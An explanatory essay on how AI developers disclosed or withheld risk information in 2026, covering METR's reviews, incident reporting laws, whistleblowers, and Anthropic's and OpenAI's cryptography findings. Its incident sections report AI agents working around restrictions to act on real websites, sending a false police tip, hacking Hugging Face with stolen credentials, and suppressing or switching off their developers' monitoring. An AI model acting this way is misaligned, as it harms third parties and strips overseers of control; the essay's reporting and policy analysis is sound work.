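METR was more critical in its next review, which covered the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI that automates research. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe was very low, based partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR found that the survey provided little evidence either way, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that emerged after the model's release. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's original evidence alone.

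A missing answer is a small mistake, but someone who could read only Anthropic's summary of the survey would probably never have found it. METR's access therefore did more good here than checking the redactions alone would have. METR also seems to have shifted its priorities away from the redactions. It put its approval of them in the executive summary of its 2025 review, but its 2026 summaries contain no such verdict and concentrate on whether the evidence supports the conclusions.

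METR also published its criticism, although it depends on Anthropic for access. This makes its milder verdict in 2025 more credible.

### Four companies in one report

The reviews of Anthropic began with a document the company had written, but METR wrote the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, itself. METR wanted to know whether AI agents could start running without their developers' knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI internally.

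METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which of its non-public information METR could use, and could ask METR to remove the company's name from the rest. After that, METR wrote the public report without needing anyone's approval. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments. This gave METR more independence than it had in some earlier evaluations, which it had to submit to companies for approval.

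The companies still had a lot of influence over the evidence. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledged that this judgement was subjective. It also admitted that companies had removed some interesting details that supported its main claims. Unlike readers of the 2025 review, readers of the Frontier Risk Report usually can't see where each gap is, and have to accept METR's general statement that nothing else important was missing.

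Each company could also leave the project without a public announcement until it approved its information. The public therefore knows that four companies stayed, but not whether a fifth took part and then left. A company with bad results would have had the strongest reason to leave, so the published report may make the industry look better than a compulsory one would have.

METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships with the companies made it slower to challenge redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that were not very relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. These choices are understandable for a first attempt, but they mean that customers and regulators cannot learn from the report which company is the most careless.

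### What a reviewer can vouch for

A reviewer in METR's position can say whether the company's stated reasons for the redactions fit the removed text, and whether anything in that text contradicts the published conclusion. This check is useful because a company has good reason not to redact a damning paragraph as a trade secret when the reviewer has read it.

The easiest way for a company to evade outside review of its redactions is to withhold the material from the reviewer too. METR could question Anthropic, but it had no power to search the company's files or compel employees to answer. It could catch an honest mistake, as it did with the training pressure, but a determined company could probably have deceived it. Financial auditors have a similar problem, but they can ask a client's bank to confirm a balance. METR had few such independent sources apart from its own tests of the models.

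Confidentiality also makes a reviewer's objections harder to judge than its approval. If METR thought Anthropic had hidden something important, it could say so, but might not be able to say what. The public would then have to decide which organisation to believe based on their reputations.

The EU Code partly addresses this for outside evaluators who test models after release. Companies that sign the Code still choose these evaluators, but they must publish their selection criteria and must not retaliate against the evaluators. They normally cannot delay the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. The evaluators must also be financially independent of the company.

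Regulators could also make later checks more reliable with very little effort. SB 53 requires a company to keep the unredacted text for five years, but not to prove that it hasn't changed the text. If the company published a hash commitment to the full document, as Anthropic does for software flaws it hasn't published, the attorney general could detect any later changes.

### A false tip to the police

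Besides making redactions, a company can keep information from the public by choosing when to report that something has gone wrong. Two incidents from July 2026 provide a test of how companies make that choice when they have to report on themselves.

In one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed this on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, along with other cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

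Anthropic described the impact as minimal. This seems fair for the tip itself, which had been marked as spam. But the company also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, so it evidently did not consider the underlying problem minor. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

Knowing that a chatbot once sent nonsense to the police would not help anyone cause a catastrophe, so fear of misuse cannot explain the delay. The need to investigate is a better excuse, since a company that publishes after the first strange log entry may get the facts wrong, and Anthropic found related cases that it could report together. Still, Anthropic could have told the police privately as soon as it knew and published the full account later, much as a software company warns its customers before it understands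 every detail of an attack.

The police complained about detection as well as reporting, and no disclosure rule can make a company report an incident it hasn't noticed. California's 15-day deadline starts when the company discovers the incident. New York's 72-hour deadline starts when the company decides that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, which makes it harder for the company to delay reporting by putting off that decision.

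The false tip probably did not count as a reportable incident anyway. Both state laws reserve the term "critical safety incident" for four situations:

- someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

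A false tip that hurts nobody falls outside the first three, and deceiving the police is not the same as deceiving the developer. Anthropic was therefore probably free to keep this embarrassing story to itself, and the police might never have traced the tip to an AI model, so the company deserves some credit for publishing it.

### OpenAI and the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI was faster to disclose its own July incident, announcing on July 21 that its agent had hacked into Hugging Face's servers using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw. Hugging Face could also have disclosed the hack, so OpenAI had less to gain from silence than Anthropic did.

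The dispute is about how much more there was to report. A coalition of state attorneys general demanded more transparency from OpenAI, alleging that the model had gained unauthorised access to several networks before a days-long breach of Hugging Face (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). In early October, Boone reported, OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. When Bonta sued in November, he called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents" (quoted in Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

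The figure of 80 does not show that OpenAI hid the other 79. Some may have been minor, and Bonta may have learned of some from OpenAI's own publications. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" since the attack, including publishing detailed technical and independent reports. He also said that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. The Anthropic incidents give some support to his claim that the problem is common, though it may still be serious.

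OpenAI had a legitimate reason to withhold some details in July. If the flaw at Hugging Face was still open, describing it would have helped other attackers. That risk justifies withholding the method of the attack until the flaw is fixed, but not the number of other incidents.

Agents that suppress alerts from their developer's own monitoring might fit the fourth situation in California's definition, depending on how dangerous the behaviour was. If they did, OpenAI had 15 days to tell the Office of Emergency Services. The public cannot find out whether it met that deadline, because these reports are also exempt from the public records law. From January 2027 the office must produce an annual report on such incidents, but the information in it must be anonymised and aggregated. Even if OpenAI reported on time, it therefore cannot use an official record to prove it.

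*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a law that trusts companies to manage risks and lets the government verify their claims. The report concludes that California still needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. A broader definition of such incidents would help, because 80 harmless incidents may reveal more about a company's controls than one harmful incident caused by bad luck.

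### Employees who can report without permission

METR reads only what companies choose to show it, but employees have often seen the withheld material, and California's law lets some of them report it without their employer's consent.

SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's transparency rules. An employee who knows that the company has falsely labelled an embarrassing test result a "trade secret" can therefore report the redaction.

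A company may not punish such an employee or use a contract to prevent the report. If it dismisses her and she sues, she need only show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation. Every quarter, they must share the reports with directors and senior officers, except anyone accused in the report.

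The new whistleblower rules cover only employees whose jobs include responsibility for safety incidents. An engineer who trains models but has no such responsibility isn't covered, though California's general whistleblower law may still protect him. A METR researcher who found something alarming under a non-disclosure agreement would probably have to look for protection elsewhere, because he isn't an employee of the developer. The new rules also don't protect anyone who goes to a newspaper.

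New York's original act had a broader rule that also covered contractors, subcontractors and company officers, but Cooley notes that the amendments removed the whole section. In the EU, the Code lists not retaliating against people who report risks to the authorities as one example of a healthy risk culture, but does not separately require it. The experts who led the chapter's drafting thought existing law left gaps, and recommended that the AI Office set up its own channel for anonymous reports.

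A whistleblower can also be wrong, or mistake a reasonable trade secret for a cover-up. California's law handles this fairly well by sending the information to an official who can request the unredacted text and judge the claim. Making the information public would also reveal it to attackers. From January 2027, the attorney general must give the legislature an annual, anonymised report on these disclosures, which should provide the first indication of how often employees use the law.

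## HAWK and the lattice attack: code-breaking results shown to experts before publication

Cryptographers usually publish their attacks in full, so anyone with enough training can check them, whereas readers of a redacted safety report have to trust the company or its reviewer. Cryptographers publish this way because nobody has proved that the codes protecting the internet are unbreakable. People come to trust a scheme after it survives years of attempts to break it, and they can't know how well it has survived unless the attackers publish their results.

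For the same reason, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chooses new encryption standards through public contests. Several entries in the contest that produced its current post-quantum standards turned out to be insecure, and a laptop could completely break one of them, SIKE, in an hour. It was much better to learn this during the contest than after banks and browsers had adopted the scheme.

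Anthropic published two sets of code-breaking results in 2026, after showing each to selected experts. The first preview, in the summer, attracted little attention. During the second, in November, rumours spread that AI had broken the encryption used by banks.

### HAWK

HAWK is a proposed digital signature scheme, a method of proving that a message or software comes from the right sender. Leo Ducas was on the international team that developed it, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). HAWK was meant to withstand quantum computers and to be more efficient than its rivals. It had survived two years of expert review and reached the third round of a NIST contest, but was not yet in use.

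HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that an attacker who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice could exploit it, but they didn't know whether anyone could find one. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview found one in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The researcher who supervised it was not an expert on lattices. Several copies of the model worked together, and one found a way to use the key idea after another had rejected it as infeasible.

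The attack roughly halves HAWK's strength in bits, and each lost bit halves the attacker's work. For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the expected work fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a reduction by a factor of about 67 million. HAWK's designers had offered this version as a challenge for attackers, not for real use, and the larger versions remain impractical to attack. Doubling the size of the keys would restore the lost strength but remove much of HAWK's advantage over other schemes.

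Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners. On July 28 it published a paper with demonstration code and announced the attack on NIST's public mailing list. The designers therefore had four to eight weeks before publication to look for a mistake. They helped Anthropic verify the result, and withdrew HAWK on July 29 after confirming it. That day, The Hacker News (2026) could not find an independent reproduction of the full attack. But the designers' confirmation was strong evidence, since few people had more reason to want the attack to fail.

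They could check it quickly because the attack on HAWK-256 runs in a few hours. Anthropic's other main attack that month, on the weakened version of AES, was impossible to run in practice. Claude developed the idea in a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Anthropic also mentioned a practical attack on a weakened version of LEA, a cipher for small devices, but did not publish the full results because it was still trying to understand them. A developer may thus withhold a result it is unsure of even when it doesn't fear misuse.

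Matthew Green thought the AES result was only a small step, but the HAWK result was very meaningful because the scheme had had a real chance of becoming a standard. He was most concerned that the HAWK attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. Claude had applied well-known tools more thoroughly than the human experts had. Another good model could have done the same, which is a reason to doubt that secrecy would have lasted. Green thought the timing was somewhat lucky, because organisations were already replacing their older codes and could still change their minds about the replacements.

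### The lattice papers

In November, Anthropic had a result that was harder to assess. An internal research version of Claude had found a new way for a quantum computer to attack the mathematical problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of NIST's post-quantum standards. Unlike HAWK, these were already in use. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) noted that most web servers and browsers support ML-KEM, and that Signal and iMessage use it.

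Both standards rely on structured lattices, whose algebraic pattern makes encryption more efficient. The best practical attacks ignore this pattern, but Claude's algorithm exploits it, which greatly reduces the work for very large lattices. For a lattice with a fixed number of components, each of size n, the work grows roughly as n raised to a multiple of log n. This is called quasi-polynomial growth, and it is much slower than exponential growth.

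Two hypothetical attacks show the difference. One takes 2ⁿ steps and the other takes n to the power of log₂ n. When n is 256, they take 2²⁵⁶ and 2⁶⁴ steps. Doubling n to 512 raises the first to 2⁵¹², but the second only to 2⁸¹. A designer who relied on a larger n for protection would get far less than expected against the second attack.

This simple formula leaves out several enormous factors, so the real algorithm takes vastly more steps. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The standards also keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding components, so the slow growth in steps as n increases doesn't directly weaken their larger versions. Nobody has a quantum computer that could run even the attacks on older codes, which need far less computation.

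Anthropic released four papers on November 30. Martin (2026) reported in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that three of them supported the security of lattice-based cryptography. Anthropic said it had found no better way to attack any mainstream lattice scheme with ordinary computers.

### Experts who saw the attack first

Two weeks earlier, on November 16, Anthropic had shown the results to several members of what became known as the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). The group has 21 members, including Green, Dan Boneh of Stanford and Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT, who serve in a personal capacity. Most work at universities in the United States and Europe, and none lists an affiliation with Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The group aims to review advances in code-breaking and to advise on how to disclose a break, communicate with the people affected,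 and prepare for the next one.

Its first statement, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), appeared on the same day as the papers. The group concluded that the attack "falls far short of compromising the current NIST standards" and that organisations should continue moving to post-quantum cryptography. Delay would leave them dependent on older codes that a quantum computer could break far more easily. It also recommended:

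- using the highest security level that each application can support;
- combining schemes based on different kinds of mathematics, so that one discovery can't break them all;
- building systems in which engineers can quickly replace a broken scheme;
- standardising more alternatives, even if they are less efficient.

The group asked AI companies to publish their failures as well as their successes, including which attacks they tried, which systems resisted, and how much effort they spent on each. Without this information, outsiders can't tell whether a company that says nothing about a cipher has models that failed to break it, has never tested them on it, or has broken it and withheld the result.

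The preview's main benefit was that outside experts had judged how severe the attack was before the public saw it. A headline about AI weakening the newest encryption standards could have led engineers to replace them in a hurry. Ryan advised organisations that already used the standards to do nothing for now, because a mistake made while rushing to change keys or ciphers was riskier than the attack. Anthropic also called the attack impractical against ML-KEM and ML-DSA in its paper, but people had more reason to believe specialists who didn't work for the company.

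CIRG resembles METR in this respect, but CIRG's readers could immediately study the complete papers and check the reviewers as well as the company. METR's readers never saw the text that Anthropic had removed from its safety reports. Ryan, who works at the security firm Trail of Bits, published a similar verdict the next day.

Being able to check the results matters because the group is still informal. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, found nothing on the group's website about how it chooses cases, how it will publish its findings, or whether it has any formal authority. In its statement, the group does not say what conditions, if any, Anthropic attached to the preview. Some members specialise in lattice-based cryptography, so they understand the attack better than almost anyone but also have a professional interest in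 the reputation of such schemes. If a company withheld an attack and published only the group's verdict, outsiders would need to know much more about these arrangements.

### How the rumours grew

People had begun to suspect something before Anthropic showed its results to the group. In October, OpenAI published hundreds of mathematics papers by an AI model, and *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) remarked that cryptography was conspicuously absent. Georgy Flerov had noticed the same kind of clue in the physics journals of 1942, but a missing subject is weak evidence when a company has published only one batch of papers.

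The preview produced more clues. On November 17, the day after Anthropic shared its results, cryptographers held a closed meeting at MIT. According to an industry commentator cited by the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* (科技日报, *AI破解重要加密算法传闻搅动密码学界*, 2026), the online agenda listed a session on interpreting Anthropic's results, but the session's title later changed to "Discussion".

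On November 25, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote on his blog that he was "virtually certain" that Anthropic and OpenAI had one or more "bombshells" about code-breaking. Two days later he said that the breakthrough he expected would not immediately threaten any existing system, but that he had also heard countless rumours of other discoveries, some of which would be an immediate threat if true.

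The reassuring half of this message was lost as the news spread. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rumors of AI Cryptography Breakthrough Spark Frenzy* (2026) describes how the speculation turned into a story that AI had found a fast way to factor large numbers. Such a method would endanger RSA, an older and widely used encryption method that is not based on lattices. Elon Musk said he had heard the rumour from several people. Tangermann's *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (2026) reports that by the morning of November 30, Germany's cybersecurity agency was "intensively reviewing" claims that someone had broken RSA-2048.

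CIRG had by then unintentionally made matters worse. Over the weekend Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, posted a link to its website, which listed a "forthcoming statement" and gave no hint of the subject. To an anxious reader, it looked as if 21 leading cryptographers had formed an emergency committee and an Anthropic employee was announcing it. Weis then explained that the group was independent of his employer, that he had shared the link because he liked the group's goal, and that he had not meant to be vague. According to Wheatley's *Cryptography researchers form new group amid rising speculation about AI's ability to break encryption* (2026), the original post appears to have increased the speculation.

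The group could have avoided much of this by launching months earlier, when it had nothing to announce, or by publishing its website and its statement together. A permanent body that met regularly and often issued routine assessments would reveal less, because outsiders could not treat every meeting as a sign of trouble.

Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur whom Anthropic had briefed, also revealed the topic by accident. He posted a hash of the main paper's title so that he could later prove he had known it. Another person used two AI models to guess titles until a guess produced the same hash. Hoskinson had apparently not added random text to the title before hashing it, which would have prevented this.

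### Waiting to communicate

In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) used the episode to argue that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. Cryptographers expect their algorithms to fail eventually and have prepared for it with standards bodies, disclosure procedures and plans for replacing broken schemes. In her view, CIRG was part of this preparation, but people took evidence of coordination as evidence of catastrophe. She thought everyone should have waited for the disclosure, and that journalists and policymakers should rely on independent cryptographers instead of "breathless commentary". She argued that bad information at such moments can damage trust in secure communication more than the flaws do.

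This is good advice for commentators with no new facts, but it is harder for security officials to follow, because they don't know when the disclosure will come or whether it will answer their questions. Germany's agency could hardly ignore a claim that someone had broken RSA just because the claim was probably false.

Aaronson (2026) drew nearly the opposite conclusion in *Now It Can Be Told*. He wrote that he had only refused to lie when readers asked him direct questions. Since the attack posed no imminent threat, he did not understand why Anthropic hadn't released the paper as soon as the rumours started. 科技日报 asked whether the public would have learned of the results promptly if Aaronson and others had not talked. Anthropic had already arranged for experts to review the results, so it probably meant to publish them, but no date was public.

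The events of that week support Aaronson on one point. Because of the partial secrecy, people knew that something important existed but not what it was, and many assumed the worst. Full secrecy or full publication would have made it less likely that a discovery about lattices would become a rumour about RSA. However, the reviewers had only had the papers for nine days when Aaronson wrote his first post. If Anthropic had published at once, the group might not have had its cost estimate ready, and the phrase "quantum attack on the new standards" could also have caused panic.

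Anthropic could instead have confirmed in a sentence or two that its result concerned lattices, did not affect RSA and was impractical. Rivals would have learned where to look, but only a few days before they could read the whole paper. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi did something similar when he posted that he had seen a "very significant" result that did not concern RSA.

If a company always denies false rumours, people will take its silence as confirmation when a rumour is true. Anthropic may already have been in that position. According to Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (2026), separate, unpublished findings by both Anthropic and OpenAI prompted the NSA's warning two days after the lattice papers appeared. The companies have not said when they made these findings, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic could honestly have issued a general reassurance in November.

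### Why Anthropic could publish everything

Publishing the HAWK attack in full was an easy decision because nobody uses HAWK, so attackers couldn't use the details to steal from anyone. NIST and HAWK's designers needed those details to decide whether to continue with the scheme, and withholding them could have let a weak scheme become a standard.

Deciding whether to publish the lattice papers required more judgement, because the standards were in use and publication was safe only because the attack was impractical, which could change. CIRG thinks it reasonable to expect improvements soon, and Aaronson points out that people often reduce the kind of enormous factors that make this algorithm so slow. By publishing, Anthropic gave a starting point to everyone who might improve the attack.

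But those people would still need a large quantum computer, so defenders probably have years to respond. Defenders also can't replace an encryption standard in private, because NIST, browser makers, messaging companies and many others have to agree on a successor. Microsoft's researchers, by contrast, could fix DNA screening by contacting a handful of software developers. In terms of the earlier calculation, publication makes repairs much faster and adds very little immediate harm.

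Secrecy would also have carried a risk that does not arise with most software flaws, because spies can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them when they have a better method, perhaps a decade later. If ML-KEM does turn out to be weak, each month that people use it without a second layer of protection puts more messages at risk. An early warning lets people add that layer before they send anything that must stay secret for long.

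The US government received both sets of results before the public did. This early access was almost worthless because no spy could use either attack, but early access to a practical attack would be extremely valuable to the NSA's code-breakers. 科技日报 ended its account by asking how the world could use AI to strengthen everyone's security without letting it become a secret weapon that individual countries use to read others' messages.

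## December 2026: weaknesses in internet cryptography whose details are withheld

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed weaknesses in cryptography that people rely on today. An attacker reportedly wouldn't need a quantum computer to exploit them. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and withheld the details from the public. By contrast, spies could not have used the lattice attack that Anthropic published in November.

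### From private reports to public warnings

The government knew about the problem long before the public did. VandeHei reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google began telling officials in the summer that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They spoke to the NSA and to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates AI models for the Commerce Department. The companies had not cracked encryption, but they believed they plausibly could if they used enough computing power.

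Tangermann relays a New York Times account that Anthropic knew about the weakness by October and that OpenAI replicated it in November. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that Anthropic paused its code-breaking research in October and that Google largely stopped its own in November, both at the NSA's request.

| Date (2026) | Event | Basis |
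|---|---|---|
| Summer | Companies and officials begin private talks | Press reports |
| October | Anthropic knows of the weakness and pauses related research | Press reports |
| November | OpenAI replicates the finding, Google largely stops its research | Press reports |
| December 2 | The NSA and two other offices issue warnings | Official statements |
| December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm that they found weaknesses | Official statement |
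| December 7 | The New York Times names elliptic-curve cryptography | Press report |
| By December 8 | Anthropic restricts code-breaking research with its models | Official statement |

In a press release on December 2, the NSA told the owners and suppliers of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It described the discoveries, together with quantum computing, as a "significant threat", and wrote that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. The NSA was much calmer in a joint statement issued the same day with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The three offices praised American technology companies at length and judged, in consultation with them, that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

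The two warnings differ partly because they address different audiences. People who run classified networks have to protect some secrets for decades, so a danger that is years away already matters to them. The warnings are also consistent, because a threat can be significant without being immediate. But the careful phrase "immediate and widespread" leaves room for an immediate threat to a few valuable targets, or a widespread one in a few years.

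Even the calmer statement was unusual. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* reports that Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician at Florida Atlantic University, called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare". On the same day, eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, endorsed the call for a faster switch. VandeHei writes that the NSA issued its warning sooner than even the AI companies had expected.

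### What the companies disclosed

Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the NSA had been referring to their findings. Their statement is only a few paragraphs long.

| Subject | Disclosed | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Each company found weaknesses separately, "in recent months", while testing unreleased models | The exact dates and the names of the models |
| Affected codes | Some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but not the US post-quantum standards | The names of the algorithms |
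| Type of weakness | It lies in the underlying mathematics, has always existed and is unrelated to the lattice papers | The methods |
| Danger | No immediate threat to the public | How much time, money or computing power an attack would take |
| Response | The companies told the government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security | Who else has seen the findings, and when the companies might publish them |

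The companies openly said that they were withholding their methods and the exact timelines of discovery. They left out the rest without comment.

The most important omission may be how much money or computing time an attack would take. A weakness that anyone can exploit for $1,000 calls for emergency action, while one that would occupy a government's largest computers for a year calls for a quick but orderly replacement. The reviewers of the lattice papers could give the public a rough estimate, but the December statement contains none.

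The companies had planned to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in several years' time. They now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, with the most critical systems done earlier. Moving a large company's systems that fast is expensive, so they evidently take the danger seriously, but the timetable suggests they don't expect an attack within weeks. They may be preparing for the next discovery as much as for this one.

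The weaknesses are mathematical, so engineers cannot fix them with an ordinary patch. A programmer who forgot to check a password can correct the mistake in an afternoon, but if the mathematics behind a cryptographic method is weaker than people thought, every program that uses the method is exposed, even if it uses it correctly, and engineers have to replace the method.

### How voluntary the silence was

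Anthropic and OpenAI say they made the decision in "close consultation" with the government. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a different account on a podcast the next day. According to Geo News, he thought the government was right to claim authority over who may see such sensitive work, and when. That would mean the government made the decision and consulted the companies.

The companies have publicly acknowledged withholding findings, but not stopping the search for more. According to the timeline in *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, an essay by the University of Michigan cryptographer Grubbs (2026), the Financial Times reported on December 4 that the NSA had asked the leading laboratories to pause their code-breaking investigations and leave further work to small teams that cooperate with the agency. The companies' joint statement does not mention a pause, but it approvingly cites a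 well-known cryptographer's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries. This reads like a polite objection to a request the companies had already accepted.

The NSA has replied only in general terms. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported on December 8 that the agency was disputing the accounts of a requested pause. According to Grubbs's summary, the NSA said it was working with the laboratories to protect their research and staff from foreign spies, and denied that it wanted to slow technological progress. Both statements could be true even if the agency had asked three companies to stop one narrow kind of research. The stated aim is plausible, since VandeHei also reports that intelligence officials feared China would steal the work.

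Nobody has reported a legal order, so the restraint was probably voluntary in the narrow sense that the companies could have refused without breaking a law. Refusing would still have been risky, because the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, and a company that expects to need officials' goodwill for its next release has good reason to agree to a request about its research. The companies also had their own reasons to keep quiet, since their systems depend on the affected codes and anyone who stole the method could use it against them. Because the companies' interests and the government's wishes largely coincided, outsiders can't tell what would have happened if they had conflicted.

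The arrangement could become less voluntary. The NSA is considering security clearances for this research and a right for the government to see it first. These would come with limits on what commercial customers can do with AI models. Reuters could not find out whether these limits would be formal rules, which agency would enforce them, or how widely they would apply. One of its sources said the government might classify the work of some foreign cryptographers at American companies, who would then no longer be allowed to read their own research.

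### The agency's two jobs

The NSA protects American secrets and also reads other countries' messages, so it can benefit from a weakness that everybody else would want fixed. This makes it a questionable judge of how long a weakness should stay secret.

In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. The agency says it is the largest employer of mathematicians in the United States, and the last American code-breaking successes publicly known in detail date from the Second World War. Soghoian argues that if the agency had found the weaknesses earlier and kept them for its own use, it would be partly responsible for the rushed and expensive replacement now beginning. He has no evidence that it did, and says that only people with access to classified information could know.

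The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to reveal the security flaws it finds. Soghoian considers the process biased towards secrecy and doubts that it covers attacks on the mathematics of codes. He wants people from outside the security agencies to take part in decisions about disclosure. The process also seems poorly suited to a flaw that a private company has found and brought to the government.

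In this case the NSA pushed for repairs publicly and faster than the companies expected, which is some evidence against the suspicion that it wanted to keep the weaknesses usable. But if Anthropic reported its finding promptly in October, as the joint statement implies, the agency may have known for about two months of a weakness that its targets did not know about.

### The voluntary review of 1981

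The NSA has asked cryptographers to limit what they publish before. In the late 1970s, university researchers began to publish strong codes, and the agency feared that this would help foreign governments protect their messages. At its request, the American Council on Education, an association of universities and colleges, convened the Public Cryptography Study Group. In February 1981 the group recommended a trial of voluntary review before publication. Authors would send their papers to the NSA, which could ask them to change or withhold material. An advisory committee would consider disputes, but authors who still disagreed could publish anyway.

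One member, George Davida, dissented and argued that the restraints were unnecessary. Davida was a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and the government had placed a secrecy order on one of his inventions in 1978.

Some authors and employers sent in papers under the scheme, but many others did not, and the practice faded as academic cryptography grew. The scheme could fail even when an employer cooperated. In 1989, Xerox submitted a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle that described new ciphers. The NSA asked the company not to publish it, and Xerox, a large government contractor, agreed. But one of the paper's reviewers gave a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online.

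The NSA is in a stronger position in 2026 than it was in 1981, when it had to persuade hundreds of academics. Most of them had little to lose by ignoring it, and a single refusal was enough to make a result public. This time it reportedly had to persuade only three companies, all of which need the government's cooperation to do business. However, it has no more influence over foreign laboratories than it had over foreign universities.

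In some ways the older scheme was also fairer. It had a published procedure and a committee to hear objections, and it let researchers investigate whatever they liked. The reported arrangement of 2026 has no public rules, and it affects the research as well as the papers. Reuters compares the proposed clearances with the US government's attempt in the 1990s to control the use and export of strong encryption programs, an attempt that eventually failed.

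### Who could check the finding

The only confirmation from outside the companies and the US government came from Britain. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told the Financial Times the discovery was "new" and "valid". His agency said the discovery concerned algorithms now in use, other than those in Anthropic's lattice papers, and he saw no immediate threat.

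This makes it very unlikely that the companies invented or badly misunderstood the result, but it is weaker support for the claim that the threat isn't immediate. The British agency had learned of the discovery from the NSA, and it belongs to GCHQ, Britain's code-breaking service, which has the same divided interests. It is also unclear whether British mathematicians worked through the attack themselves or relied on the briefing.

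Independent cryptographers could not examine the finding and publish their own conclusions. Soghoian wrote on December 4 that most academics had been silent about it and that, as he understood it, those who knew the details were sworn to secrecy. Anyone who talked risked losing access to information about the most important event in their field during their careers. An expert who thought the official reassurance was wrong would therefore have had a strong reason not to say so.

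The companies could have made their claims easier to check without revealing the method. A panel like the Cryptography Incident Review Group, which had published its verdict on the lattice papers five days before the joint statement, could have studied the new attack in confidence and published a rough estimate of how much computation it requires. The companies could also have included a hash commitment to their own estimate in the statement. That would let readers check, when the details come out, whether "no immediate threat" was an honest summary of what the companies believed at the time.

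### Warnings that named no algorithm

Because no official named the affected codes, readers connected the warning to the only recent discovery they had heard of. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) presented the warning as following Anthropic's lattice papers. But *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) said it wasn't clear whether the agencies meant those papers, and noted that the NSA had referred to several companies and had left its recommendations on lattice-based standards unchanged. Anthropic and OpenAI settled the matter three days later.

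This was a serious misunderstanding, because the lattice attack concerns the new standards, while the secret weaknesses are in older codes. An engineer who thought the warning was about lattices could reasonably have decided to delay the move to post-quantum cryptography, the opposite of what the NSA wanted.

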